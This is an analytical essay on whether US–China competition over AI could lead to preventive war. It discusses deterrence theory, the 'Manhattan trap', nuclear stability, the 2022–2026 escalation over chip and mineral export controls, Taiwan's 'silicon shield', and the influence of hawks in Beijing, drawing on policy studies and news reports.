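*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, while the United States would still be waiting to deploy the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines. Those submarines protect the country's ability to retaliate because they are so hard to find. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to make the danger clear, and OpenAI has an interest in people thinking its technology is momentous. Still, the scenario shows how a navy's ships could become obsolete before it had time to replace them.

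Militaries also take a long time to absorb new technology. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military effect would depend mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. Mueller assumes that integrating AGI widely into economies and militaries would take more than a few years, which is far longer than China's average lag of seven months. If both figures held, China would have comparable AI well before the United States could make full use of its lead, and the shift in power would be small. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of months into a much larger gap in capability, but the leading country would still have to build the weapons.

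Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think any lead would be short-lived because the other side would steal the technology. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks leading AI companies are far from ready to stop skilled state hackers from doing so. Although weak security is a drawback for most purposes, a government that expects to steal its rival's best model next year has less reason to bomb the data centre where it runs.

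The effect of visibility is harder to assess because it could make war more or less likely. AI power is so hard to measure that both sides might expect to win, as in the version of the $100 game in which no deal was possible. Secret cyberattacks add to the problem because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

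Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, concludes that the long, uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps would prefer fast progress that other governments could follow through published tests and estimates of computing power. She also hopes AGI would help leaders foresee how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions. She estimates that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which looks too long given the progress of 2026. By her reasoning, a shorter period would be safer if rivals can see the progress.

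Brundage objects to the speed. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. As evidence, he points out that they now give outsiders a few days or weeks to test new models, whereas they sometimes used to hold a model back for many months.

Powell's account of the 1930s raises a different difficulty for Kreps. While Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted, it made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after becoming more confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough. Learning the truth about a rival prevents war only if the truth is reassuring. If both governments could see that one of them was about to gain a decisive lead, they would be in the situation of the table's first or last row, where war results without any misunderstanding. Openness seems most useful while the two countries are close, when it can show each that the other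 isn't about to gain such a lead.

### The Manhattan trap

The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and concludes that they make racing extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let the United States neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, China has as much reason to fear an American project as Americans have to fear a Chinese one. China might attack the project before it succeeded, and it would have a stronger motive to do so if the case for an American race were more convincing.

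China could respond with something short of all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman think it might try a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited too. It would have to act before the United States gained a decisive advantage, because by definition China could no longer resist one.

They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of such a war:

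- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is.
- It might keep the project secret.
- Its rivals might think they could win the race themselves.

Secrecy looks hopeless for a project that would need huge data centres. Some of China's leaders may not understand today what advanced AI could give them, but if China doesn't understand this, it isn't racing, and the main reason for American haste disappears. The third exception, that China is close enough behind to hope to catch up or overtake, probably fits the present best. That hope makes an attack less likely, but it would weaken as the American lead grew, so an American policy that succeeded in leaving China far behind would also give China more reason to attack.

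The trap depends on how quickly superintelligence would change the military balance. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if the change were gradual, other states could build their own systems and keep up, and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. Both the reason to attack and the argument for racing would then be much weaker. Their paper is therefore more effective as an argument against an all-out race than as a forecast of war, and someone who supports ordinary competition in AI could accept all of it without changing their position.

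Katzke and Futerman also argue that the race is a trust dilemma, although it is commonly seen as a prisoner's dilemma. Given the risks of war and of losing control of AI, they say, both states would prefer mutual restraint, and each would race only if it expected the other to. The game in the previous section likewise became a trust dilemma when the risk of catastrophe rose from 5% to 20%.

Trust would require a way to check that the other side was holding back. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are much less optimistic about AI in general, since its military and civilian versions are often identical and inspectors would need access to each country's military and commercial secrets. Both views could be right if a superintelligence project did stand out from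 civilian AI, but today's most advanced systems are commercial products that governments also use. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might eventually help by monitoring arms agreements and perhaps by allowing states to make promises they could not later break.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country that can still destroy its rival's cities has much less reason to fear domination. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani say that if AI undermined nuclear deterrence, it could give one state an unrivalled ability to "threaten, coerce and dominate its adversaries". How much a country has to fear from coming second in AI therefore depends largely on whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

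Fearon thinks a country is very unlikely to escape the threat of retaliation. His 2025 paper, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that it would have to either destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

A single disarming strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Fearon thinks even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably tell a leader the chance of success, because there are no real cases to base an estimate on. The opponent could also make the strike harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random, or even keeping missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters cannot go.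 A cyberattack might temporarily disable the systems that control nuclear weapons, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before those systems recovered.

A perfect defence looks harder still, because missiles that change course unpredictably could overwhelm defences, especially if they flew among decoys. A desperate government could also try to smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities and hide them there, much as smugglers bring huge amounts of drugs across guarded borders.

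Fearon uses North Korea to show how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. North Korea's economy is tiny next to that of the United States, and it has about 7% as many people, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If so, no amount of AI-driven economic growth would let one nuclear power conquer another. Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Nuclear weapons made it more like an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can hold out against a stronger opponent. Many disputes over vital interests would then depend on resolve rather than computing power.

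This is a strong argument against a planned surprise attack, and it undercuts the worst-case assumptions behind the Manhattan trap, but several other dangers remain. Countermeasures take time to build, and a country could feel exposed in the meantime. Fearon accepts that AI might make existing nuclear forces less secure for a period, and that efforts to restore their security could lead to an arms race and riskier handling of the weapons. One example would be letting machines decide when to launch, which Rendall and colleagues think might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

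Governments may also act on a mistaken fear. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than what AI can really do. Brundage warns that a state might feel an overwhelming need to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely, but sees more risk in an intense crisis, when each side fears that the other is about to attack. The history of the nuclear age mostly supports him on premeditated attacks, since no nuclear power has ever tried to disarm another, but there have been several near misses during crises.

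Nuclear weapons also do little against subversion. A rival's AI could bring down a government without an invasion by turning its people or officials against it. Fearon regards mass persuasion of this kind as fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more division and distrust instead. He is probably right. But the Chinese Communist Party cares a great deal about controlling information and might take the possibility more seriously than he does.

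### Whether an attack would stop a rival

A preventive attack also needs a target. When Israel bombed Osirak, it had one reactor to hit. An AI programme has data centres, chip factories, power lines, researchers and the models themselves, and Mueller notes that an attacker could choose among missiles, hacking, sabotage, bribery and assassination. Having so many targets makes a programme hard to defend completely, but also hard to destroy. Engineers can copy a model to another site, which they cannot do with a reactor. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and the attacker would then have to strike again or face an angrier rival.

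Some parts of a programme would take much longer to replace. The most advanced chips come from a small number of suppliers, and Brundage thinks it would be feasible to know where most of the chips are. An attacker who destroyed enough of them could set a rival back by more than a few months. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI work over several protected data centres, which would reduce the temptation to attack. All of this assumes that building AGI will take ever more computing power. If a breakthrough let researchers build it with far fewer chips, bombing would achieve even less.

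The inequality models war as a single gamble for everything, so it is a poor guide to small attacks. Corrupting a rival's training data or damaging a transformer might take few resources. It might also be hard to trace, which weakens any threat of punishment. Mueller points out that making such attacks likely to fail isn't enough to deter them, since an attacker who loses almost nothing can keep trying. Covert sabotage over AI therefore seems considerably more likely than open war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for dominance, while *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* prefers mutual restraint and reassurance. Sabotage is risky because the victim might mistake it for preparation for a larger attack.

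China might have better options than sabotage. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States pay for the hardest research, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. Attacking American laboratories would interrupt the research China hoped to take. Taking American research would also suit the emphasis on practical uses in China's five-year plan. But this strategy would stop making sense if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence could prevent others from building it.

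### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios for preventive war and conclude that its probability is low. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of their study, reports the same result. Because nobody has ever had AGI, there are no past cases to count, so their conclusion is a judgement based on scenarios and does not include a numerical probability.

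Their comparison runs against the usual worry in Washington that China will attack as it falls behind. The inequality suggests one reason why the leader might be the more dangerous side. Suppose only one country has AGI, so it would now win a war with probability 0.9, but it expects that chance to fall to 0.5 when its rival catches up. Even if war costs 0.45, attacking is worth 0.45 to that country, while the best peace is worth about 0.15. The cost would have to rise above 0.8 for it to prefer peace. Judging by the current state of the competition, that country would be the United States.

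A country with a monopoly could therefore be tempted to attack if it thought it could bear the damage to itself. Few American presidents would think so if China could still destroy several American cities, so the monopoly would have to change the nuclear balance before it made war attractive. Trump's willingness to let China buy advanced chips also counts against such an attack for now.

A series of RAND exercises offers a little evidence that people become more aggressive when they believe the winner will take all. Participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing normal government procedures. People in an exercise face none of the consequences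 of war, and an aggressive response can stop well short of an attack. Still, the result fits Burdette and Demelash's claim that expectations drive the danger.

Many leaders probably don't yet hold such beliefs. A security expert interviewed by Pruet and colleagues said that officials had enough information about AI but suffered from a "visceral belief gap". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as an open question whether China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will ever become that capable, which makes a preventive war less likely.

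Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that explaining to leaders how powerful AI could become may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack. Leaving them uninformed is also risky. A leader who dismissed superintelligence for years and was then convinced by some dramatic event would have missed the time when the two countries could have adjusted gradually. The shift in power would look sudden to that leader, and sudden shifts are the most dangerous under Powell's condition.

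## Chips, minerals and Taiwan: how pressure has escalated so far

For four years the United States and China have restricted each other's access to chips, minerals and markets. This record is the best available evidence on whether competition over technology escalates, and it is mixed. Between 2022 and 2025 retaliation came faster and did more damage with almost every round. But neither government answered an economic measure with a military one, and since the truce of October 2025 Beijing has met new American restrictions mostly with protests. The dispute over Taiwan, which makes the chips both countries want, has so far remained separate.

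### From chip controls to a mineral ban

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates a new era in the rivalry from these controls and the release of ChatGPT the following month. American officials said they wanted to keep advanced computing out of Chinese weapons programmes, but Chinese companies saw the controls as an attack on their business. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the chip bans.

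China's first formal answer was a complaint to the World Trade Organization. Its later answers came within days and used minerals.

| Restriction on China | China's next move |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: US bans sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | 12 December: complaint to the World Trade Organization |
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands, under American pressure, tightens exports of chipmaking machines | 3 July: export licences for gallium and germanium |
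| 17 October 2023: US closes gaps that let Nvidia sell China slower versions of its best chips | 20 October: export licences for graphite |
| 2 December 2024: US restricts advanced memory chips and blacklists about 140 more companies | 3 December: ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |

Beijing usually said the mineral controls protected its national security, so the case for calling them retaliation rests largely on their timing. The measures in the last row came closest to military matters, because manufacturers use germanium in infrared sights and antimony in ammunition. Withholding these materials from arms makers is still far short of a military threat.

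Military relations improved during this period. China had broken off several military talks in August 2022, two months before the first chip controls, because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed to restore high-level military contacts in November 2023, a month after Washington tightened the controls.

China's larger response was to reduce its vulnerability to American restrictions. Williams describes an economic strategy aimed partly at self-sufficiency, with local governments competing to fund new technology. Even Moutai, a state-owned liquor producer, set up two funds to invest in semiconductors and biotechnology. Negotiators can suspend a tariff or an export ban, but no truce has covered this investment. If it succeeds, the United States will have less leverage over China.

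### The clash of 2025

Trump began raising tariffs on China in February 2025 and raised them much further in April. Ali Wyne of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, told The Wire China that the president and some advisers had expected China's economic troubles to force it into concessions. China matched the tariffs instead, and on 4 April it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within days both countries' tariffs exceeded 100 per cent. That month Washington also halted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls.

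China's rare-earth licensing could stop carmakers' assembly lines by cutting off their supply of magnets, whereas tariffs only made parts more expensive. Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week in May because of the shortage. Negotiators in Geneva agreed on 12 May to cut the tariffs for 90 days. The two sides soon quarrelled over how slowly China was issuing the licences, and Washington responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts. Talks in London in June settled most of that dispute.

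Washington then allowed H20 sales again, three months after stopping them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to the agreement on magnets. American officials had long insisted that they would not trade away national security controls. By trading one, they ended a dangerous round of escalation but gave China a reason to use minerals as leverage again.

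The next round was faster. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a company already on it. On 9 October China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added lithium battery technology and some industrial diamonds, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Some of the new rules covered goods made abroad that contained only traces of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. The next day Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software".

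Both governments could describe their actions as defensive. The Commerce Department was closing a loophole that let blacklisted companies buy through subsidiaries. China was responding to what it saw as a breach of the understandings reached over the summer, and Trump was responding to a threat to factories around the world.

At Busan on 30 October, each side agreed to suspend its newest measures for a year. China suspended the October controls and the 2024 mineral ban, while the United States suspended the ownership rule and cut some tariffs. The older restrictions stayed in place, including the American ban on the best chips and China's April licensing requirement for rare earths.

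China's October rules would have refused most licences for foreign armed forces and required case-by-case approval for work on the most advanced chips and on AI with possible military uses. Alternet's *Trump races to stop November 10 time bomb* (2026) warned that if the truce lapsed, Chinese controls could halt production of F-35 fighter jets as well as smartphones. This was the closest the trade conflict came to affecting the military balance, because a halt could have kept the United States from replacing its fighters.

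### Chip sales and distillation in 2026

The truce loosened American chip controls further, as Trump's decision to license the H200 took effect. Washington approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips to China from December 2025 to May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). About 272,000 were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

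Beijing then blocked many of the chips itself. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Chinese companies wanted the computing power, but Beijing wanted to depend less on American technology. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips and gave no reason. China did not match the American concession, perhaps because Beijing thought Washington could withdraw it.

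The two governments also began to quarrel over distillation, a way of obtaining AI capabilities without shipping anything. A developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records its answers, and trains a cheaper model to reproduce them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Chinese companies have allegedly used false accounts and other tricks to distil American models against their owners' terms of use. Distillation can make up for some of the computing power that the chip controls deny to China, which helps explain why Washington treats it as more than a commercial matter.

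OpenAI and Anthropic made such accusations early in 2026, and the White House followed on 23 April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

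China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and asked for more cooperation (Chan Ho-him, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures only if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). An advisory imposes no penalties, so both sides could still avoid escalating. Xi arrived in Washington two weeks later as planned.

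An article on Just Security, a forum for national security law, argues that the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services could gain distilled capabilities through the state's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly shown a Chinese weapon or cyberattack that depended on distillation. If Washington stopped distillation, the American lead might grow, and by the reasoning behind preventive attack, that could alarm Beijing more than the accusations do.

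On 16 November the Commerce Department took a stronger measure, a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not legally buy by renting them in foreign data centres, and American authorities suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

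China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). One easy countermeasure was to let the suspension of the 2024 mineral ban end on 27 November as scheduled. But on 24 November the ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

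### A spiral, or two countries that learned to stop

These four years can be read as a spiral in which each side restricts trade to protect itself, the other sees this as hostile, and its reply confirms the first side's fears. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described this pattern in arms races with equations. In the simplest version, each side replies with *k* times the pressure it last faced. A move of size 10 grows to about 25 after five replies if *k* is 1.2, but shrinks to less than 2 if *k* is 0.7.

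Alternatively, mutual vulnerability may lower *k*, because a government that has been hurt by its rival's retaliation becomes more careful about applying pressure. Nobody can measure *k* for a trade conflict, but the two sides' responses seem to have grown until October 2025 and shrunk since.

The spiral reading explains the first period well, especially the 11 days in autumn 2025 between the ownership rule and Trump's threat. It explains 2026 less well. Three times that year Washington took a hostile step on AI shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet: the accusation in April, the advisory in September and the new rule in November. All three meetings went ahead. Beijing also postponed a mineral ban that would otherwise have returned automatically.

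American officials have been careful too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If that is right, fear of retaliation held back an American export control, consistent with the vulnerability reading. But this is only Trump's guess about Lutnick's motives, and Commerce says it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

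Beijing may also be less likely to escalate if it doesn't blame Trump himself for US restrictions. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said Chinese officials attribute the latest curbs to divisions inside the Trump administration, and so have a reason to protect their relationship with the president. She also warned that China needs to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Dealing with Trump would become harder if Chinese officials concluded that he approved of each new restriction.

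The vulnerability reading fits the whole record better, but it justifies only temporary confidence. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026) argues that Beijing is strengthening its long-term position rather than seeking breakthroughs with Trump. If China learned to make excellent AI chips and America found other sources of magnets, either country could apply pressure with less harm to itself, and *k* might rise again. Whichever country finished first might be tempted to press its advantage before the other caught up.

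The governments have also postponed their hardest disputes. In September US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the trade talks had not covered licensed chips, according to Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). The trade truce now runs only until 10 January 2027. Wyne argued before this year's midterm elections that Trump could not risk an economic rupture ahead of them. The remote-access rule came 13 days after the elections, though the Megaspeed scandal explains the timing at least as well as the elections do.

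No military crisis over AI has yet occurred, so neither reading has been tested in the situation that matters most. Officials had weeks to negotiate over tariffs and could reverse them afterwards, whereas in a military crisis they might have only hours and could not undo any deaths. Neither government has acted as though the other were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A shortage of magnets is a good reason to compromise over export licences, but it would probably matter much less to a leader who expected their country to lose its independence.

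### Whether chips protect Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's H200, is the world's largest contract chipmaker. Many people argue that chipmaking gives Taiwan a "silicon shield", because an invasion would stop production and hurt China along with everyone else. The factories would be of little use to an occupier because they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, foreign software and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. The United States also depends on these factories, which gives it a reason to defend the island and adds to the deterrent.

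American export controls weaken the part of this shield that depends on China's own losses, because they already keep most of the best chips from China, leaving it fewer to lose. The controls also apply to the manufacturers. Officials presume that an advanced chip is subject to the controls unless it comes from an approved or authorised designer, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule gives manufacturers fewer ways to overcome that presumption. China still buys large quantities of ordinary Taiwanese chips for cars, phones and appliances, so some of the shield remains.

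To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Taiwan's advanced chips are worth 100 points to the United States and 30 to China, and a war would destroy the supply. If export controls reduced their value to China to 5, the United States would still lose 100, so the gap between American and Chinese losses would grow from 70 to 95. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about not falling behind in AI might find that wider gap tempting.

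But suppose casualties, sanctions and the risk of nuclear war would add another 1,000 points to China's losses from a war. The chips would then make up about 3% of the total before the controls and 0.5% after them. Either share would be too small to affect Beijing's decision much. So whether chips deter an attack, tempt one or make no difference depends on how large Beijing expects the other losses to be and how badly it fears an American lead.

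AI gives China another motive to attack Taiwan, because stopping chip production there would slow the American AI industry without a strike on the United States. But the chips already in American data centres would keep working, so the United States could hold its lead for some time while it expanded production elsewhere. The attack would also risk the war with America that China was trying to avoid by not bombing those data centres. It would make sense only to a leader who feared that superintelligence was close but thought a shortage of new chips could still delay it.

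Selling H200 chips to China could restore some of its stake in Taiwan's factories, which make them. This is an argument for looser export controls, but Beijing's import limits weaken it. China evidently prefers to do without some of these chips, and as its own industry improves, losing Taiwan's factories will hurt it less, whatever Washington sells. New factories in Arizona also reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Wyne thinks Trump sees Taiwan mainly as a chipmaker and has shown little concern for its security. If so, moving production to America could make him less willing to defend the island.

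There is very little evidence that chips influence Beijing's decisions about using force against Taiwan. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC was founded in 1987. China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law gives three grounds for using "non-peaceful means", none of which concerns technology: Taiwan's secession, major incidents that would lead to it, and the exhaustion of all possibilities for peaceful unification. The clearest statement linking chips to force came in 2022 from Chen Wenling, an economist at a state-backed think tank who had no authority over military policy. Chen said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on it like those on Russia.

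China's military exercises suggest the same. Large ones followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022, a meeting between Taiwan's president and Pelosi's successor as Speaker in April 2023, and the inauguration of President Lai Ching-te in May 2024. Timing alone doesn't prove what prompted an exercise, because disputes overlap. In December 2024 Taiwan reported an unusually large Chinese naval deployment about a week after new American chip controls, but Lai had also just made stops in Hawaii and Guam that Beijing condemned. China has not yet announced an exercise as a response to a chip restriction. Doing so would extend the technology dispute into military pressure for the first time.

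## Are hawks gaining ground in Beijing, and could they move policy?

Hawkish opinions are common in China, but there is little evidence that hawks have gained power over policy in the past few years. Xi Jinping controls the posts that a hawkish group would need, and by the end of October 2026 the Party had expelled many of the generals who might have led one. A more likely danger is that frightened officials will tell Xi what they think he wants to hear. He could then miscalculate even if nobody in Beijing wanted a war.

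### How Beijing makes decisions

The Communist Party makes China's main decisions and the government carries them out. Xi leads the Party as general secretary and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He also chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which sets the country's strategic direction, according to War on the Rocks, an American national security journal. A Central Science and Technology Commission has overseen technology policy since 2023. Ministries write the detailed plans, and the commerce ministry runs export controls.

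A hawk who wants to change policy therefore has to persuade Xi or wait for his successor. The clearest case of hawks getting their way came when Xi himself succeeded President Hu Jintao. After the 2008 financial crisis, many commentators and Party elites argued that China had grown too strong to keep following Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide its capabilities and bide its time. Hu tried to quiet them. In *The Four Seasons of Xi's Foreign Policy*, Czin thinks that Xi took a more hawkish line after 2012 partly because he agreed with these critics and partly to avoid being called soft, as Hu had been. In November 2013 China declared an air defence zone over the East China Sea, including islands that Japan controls. By 2015 it had reclaimed more than 3,000 acres of land in the South China Sea.

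Czin is inferring Xi's motives. He also doubts that a more cautious leader could have held the hawks back forever, so their influence may depend a good deal on how secure the leader is.

The word "faction" fits poorly while Xi Jinping controls appointments. A general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) could once improve his prospects by having served with a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission. The Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA* finds that such a tie no longer helps, while a tie to Xi does. Officers still have patrons, but Xi can remove a patron at any time, so officers cannot count on one for support in opposing his policy.

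Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes shrinking access to Chinese archives, scholars and officials. In July 2025 some analysts thought Xi was fighting to keep his position, while others thought he was still running a system designed for his own purposes. The Jamestown Foundation's China Brief (2025) warned that outsiders have a poor record of judging such struggles as they happen. According to rumours that summer, General Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior officer, was taking power from Xi, but little more than a year later Zhang had lost his posts.

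### Who the hawks are

The Chinese hawks best known abroad are military officers who threaten foreign countries on television. The security services are less visible but may have more influence, because they supply leaders with analysis. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations is a think tank within the Ministry of State Security that mainly serves the Central Foreign Affairs Commission. War on the Rocks interprets one of the think tank's reports as treating the present calm with Washington as a result of struggle and a stage in a longer contest. Someone who holds that view can still support the truce, but would expect China to need to apply pressure again.

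Planners who want technological self-reliance are hawkish in a narrower sense. They will accept economic losses to escape foreign pressure, as Beijing did when it blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, but they don't necessarily want to threaten other countries. They probably matter more than generals in disputes over chips and minerals. China Leadership Monitor points out that the army is poorly suited to protecting supply chains or financial interests.

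Nationalist commentators and ordinary nationalists make up the largest group. They hold no power over policy directly, but they can make a compromise embarrassing.

### How hawks could tip a decision

The attack inequality, *p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *dV*, compares war now with the best peace on offer. Hawks could affect a country's present chance of winning (*p*), the cost of war (*c*) and what the country expects from later peace (*V*).

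| Route to influence | Who could use it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering what Xi hears | Officers and security services | Xi's estimates of *p*, *c* and *V* |
| Making concessions look disloyal | Commentators, the public, ambitious officials | Lowers the value of peace to the leader, because a deal carries a political price |
| Causing an incident | Commanders of ships, aircraft and hacking units | No term directly, but it forces a quick decision and may raise *p* for whoever strikes first |
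| Serving as a threat in talks | Military commentators | Raises *V* if the other side offers more |
| Building self-reliance | Technology planners | Raises *V* and lowers *c* |

Self-reliance in chips has mixed effects on the risk of war. A China that makes its own chips has less to fear from future American pressure, which weakens its motive to attack. But sanctions would also hurt it less, so it would lose less by going to war.

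Small changes can decide a close choice between war and peace. One country in the earlier examples would get 0.40 from war and 0.415 from peace. It would attack if a deal lowered its leader's standing at home by more than 0.015, or if advisers overstated its present chance of winning by two percentage points.

If the advisers instead exaggerated the country's chances now and later by the same amount, *V* would rise too, because a country that expects to be strong later also expects good terms later. They would have to exaggerate by more than 15 points before the country attacked. Boasting about national strength in general is therefore much less dangerous than claiming that China can win now but won't be able to later.

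Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that hawks would have to distort the estimates much further to push a leader into a full-scale war. Hawks could more easily push a leader into a limited clash that seemed likely to do little damage, but that clash might then escalate.

Commanders could cause incidents by acting without permission. In January 2011 the Chinese air force tested its newest stealth aircraft while US Defense Secretary Robert Gates was visiting, and Czin recounts that the test took Hu by surprise. Xi's tighter control makes a deliberate stunt like that less likely, but it does less to stop a pilot from flying too close to an American aircraft.

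### Officers who threaten war on television

Foreign newspapers often quote Chinese officers who are researchers, professors or political officers, though their ranks make them sound like commanders. Andrew Chubb, who studies China's maritime disputes, examined their careers for China Brief (2013). Major General Luo Yuan had spent most of his career at a military research academy. Senior Colonel Dai Xu did political work and wrote for an air force magazine. Rear Admiral Zhang Zhaozhong was a professor who had commented on state television since 2000.

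None of the three had ever held a senior command over troops. Each said he followed Party or military discipline in public. Luo stopped writing his popular blogs in 2010, as soon as new army rules banned them, and said the role of a "rational hawk" needed proper design "at the highest level".

Chubb concludes that these officers' threats are propaganda and tell outsiders little about intentions or policy disputes. This conclusion rests on biographies and the officers' own accounts of their work, and propagandists have good reason to profess obedience. A complaint by Wang Hongguang, who had recently retired as deputy commander of a military region, is also some evidence against it. He said military pundits had caused "interference with our high-level policy decision-making and deployments". Commentators who command no troops may therefore still cause trouble for commanders.

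*Propaganda as Policy?*, the second part of Chubb's study in China Brief, examines what the threats achieve. In spring 2012 China and the Philippines were in a standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both claim. Luo appeared in Chinese media almost daily and criticised his own government for calming the situation. The Global Times published a survey in which nearly 80% of respondents supported military retaliation for "provocation" in the South China Sea. Philippine President Benigno Aquino publicly dismissed Luo's call to send in the military, but the Philippine ships eventually left and China kept control.

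After Japan's government bought three disputed islands that September, Chinese officers again warned of war. Over roughly the next year, Chinese government vessels entered the surrounding waters on more than 50 days, compared with twice in the year before. Chubb thinks the officers' threats helped China get its way in both disputes without fighting, but accepts that much else influenced the Philippine decision.

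*Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling* (Chubb 2026) develops the Scarborough case into a general theory. In this theory, vivid public anger draws foreign attention to a threat. The government's visible control over that anger then reassures the other side that conceding will end the threat.

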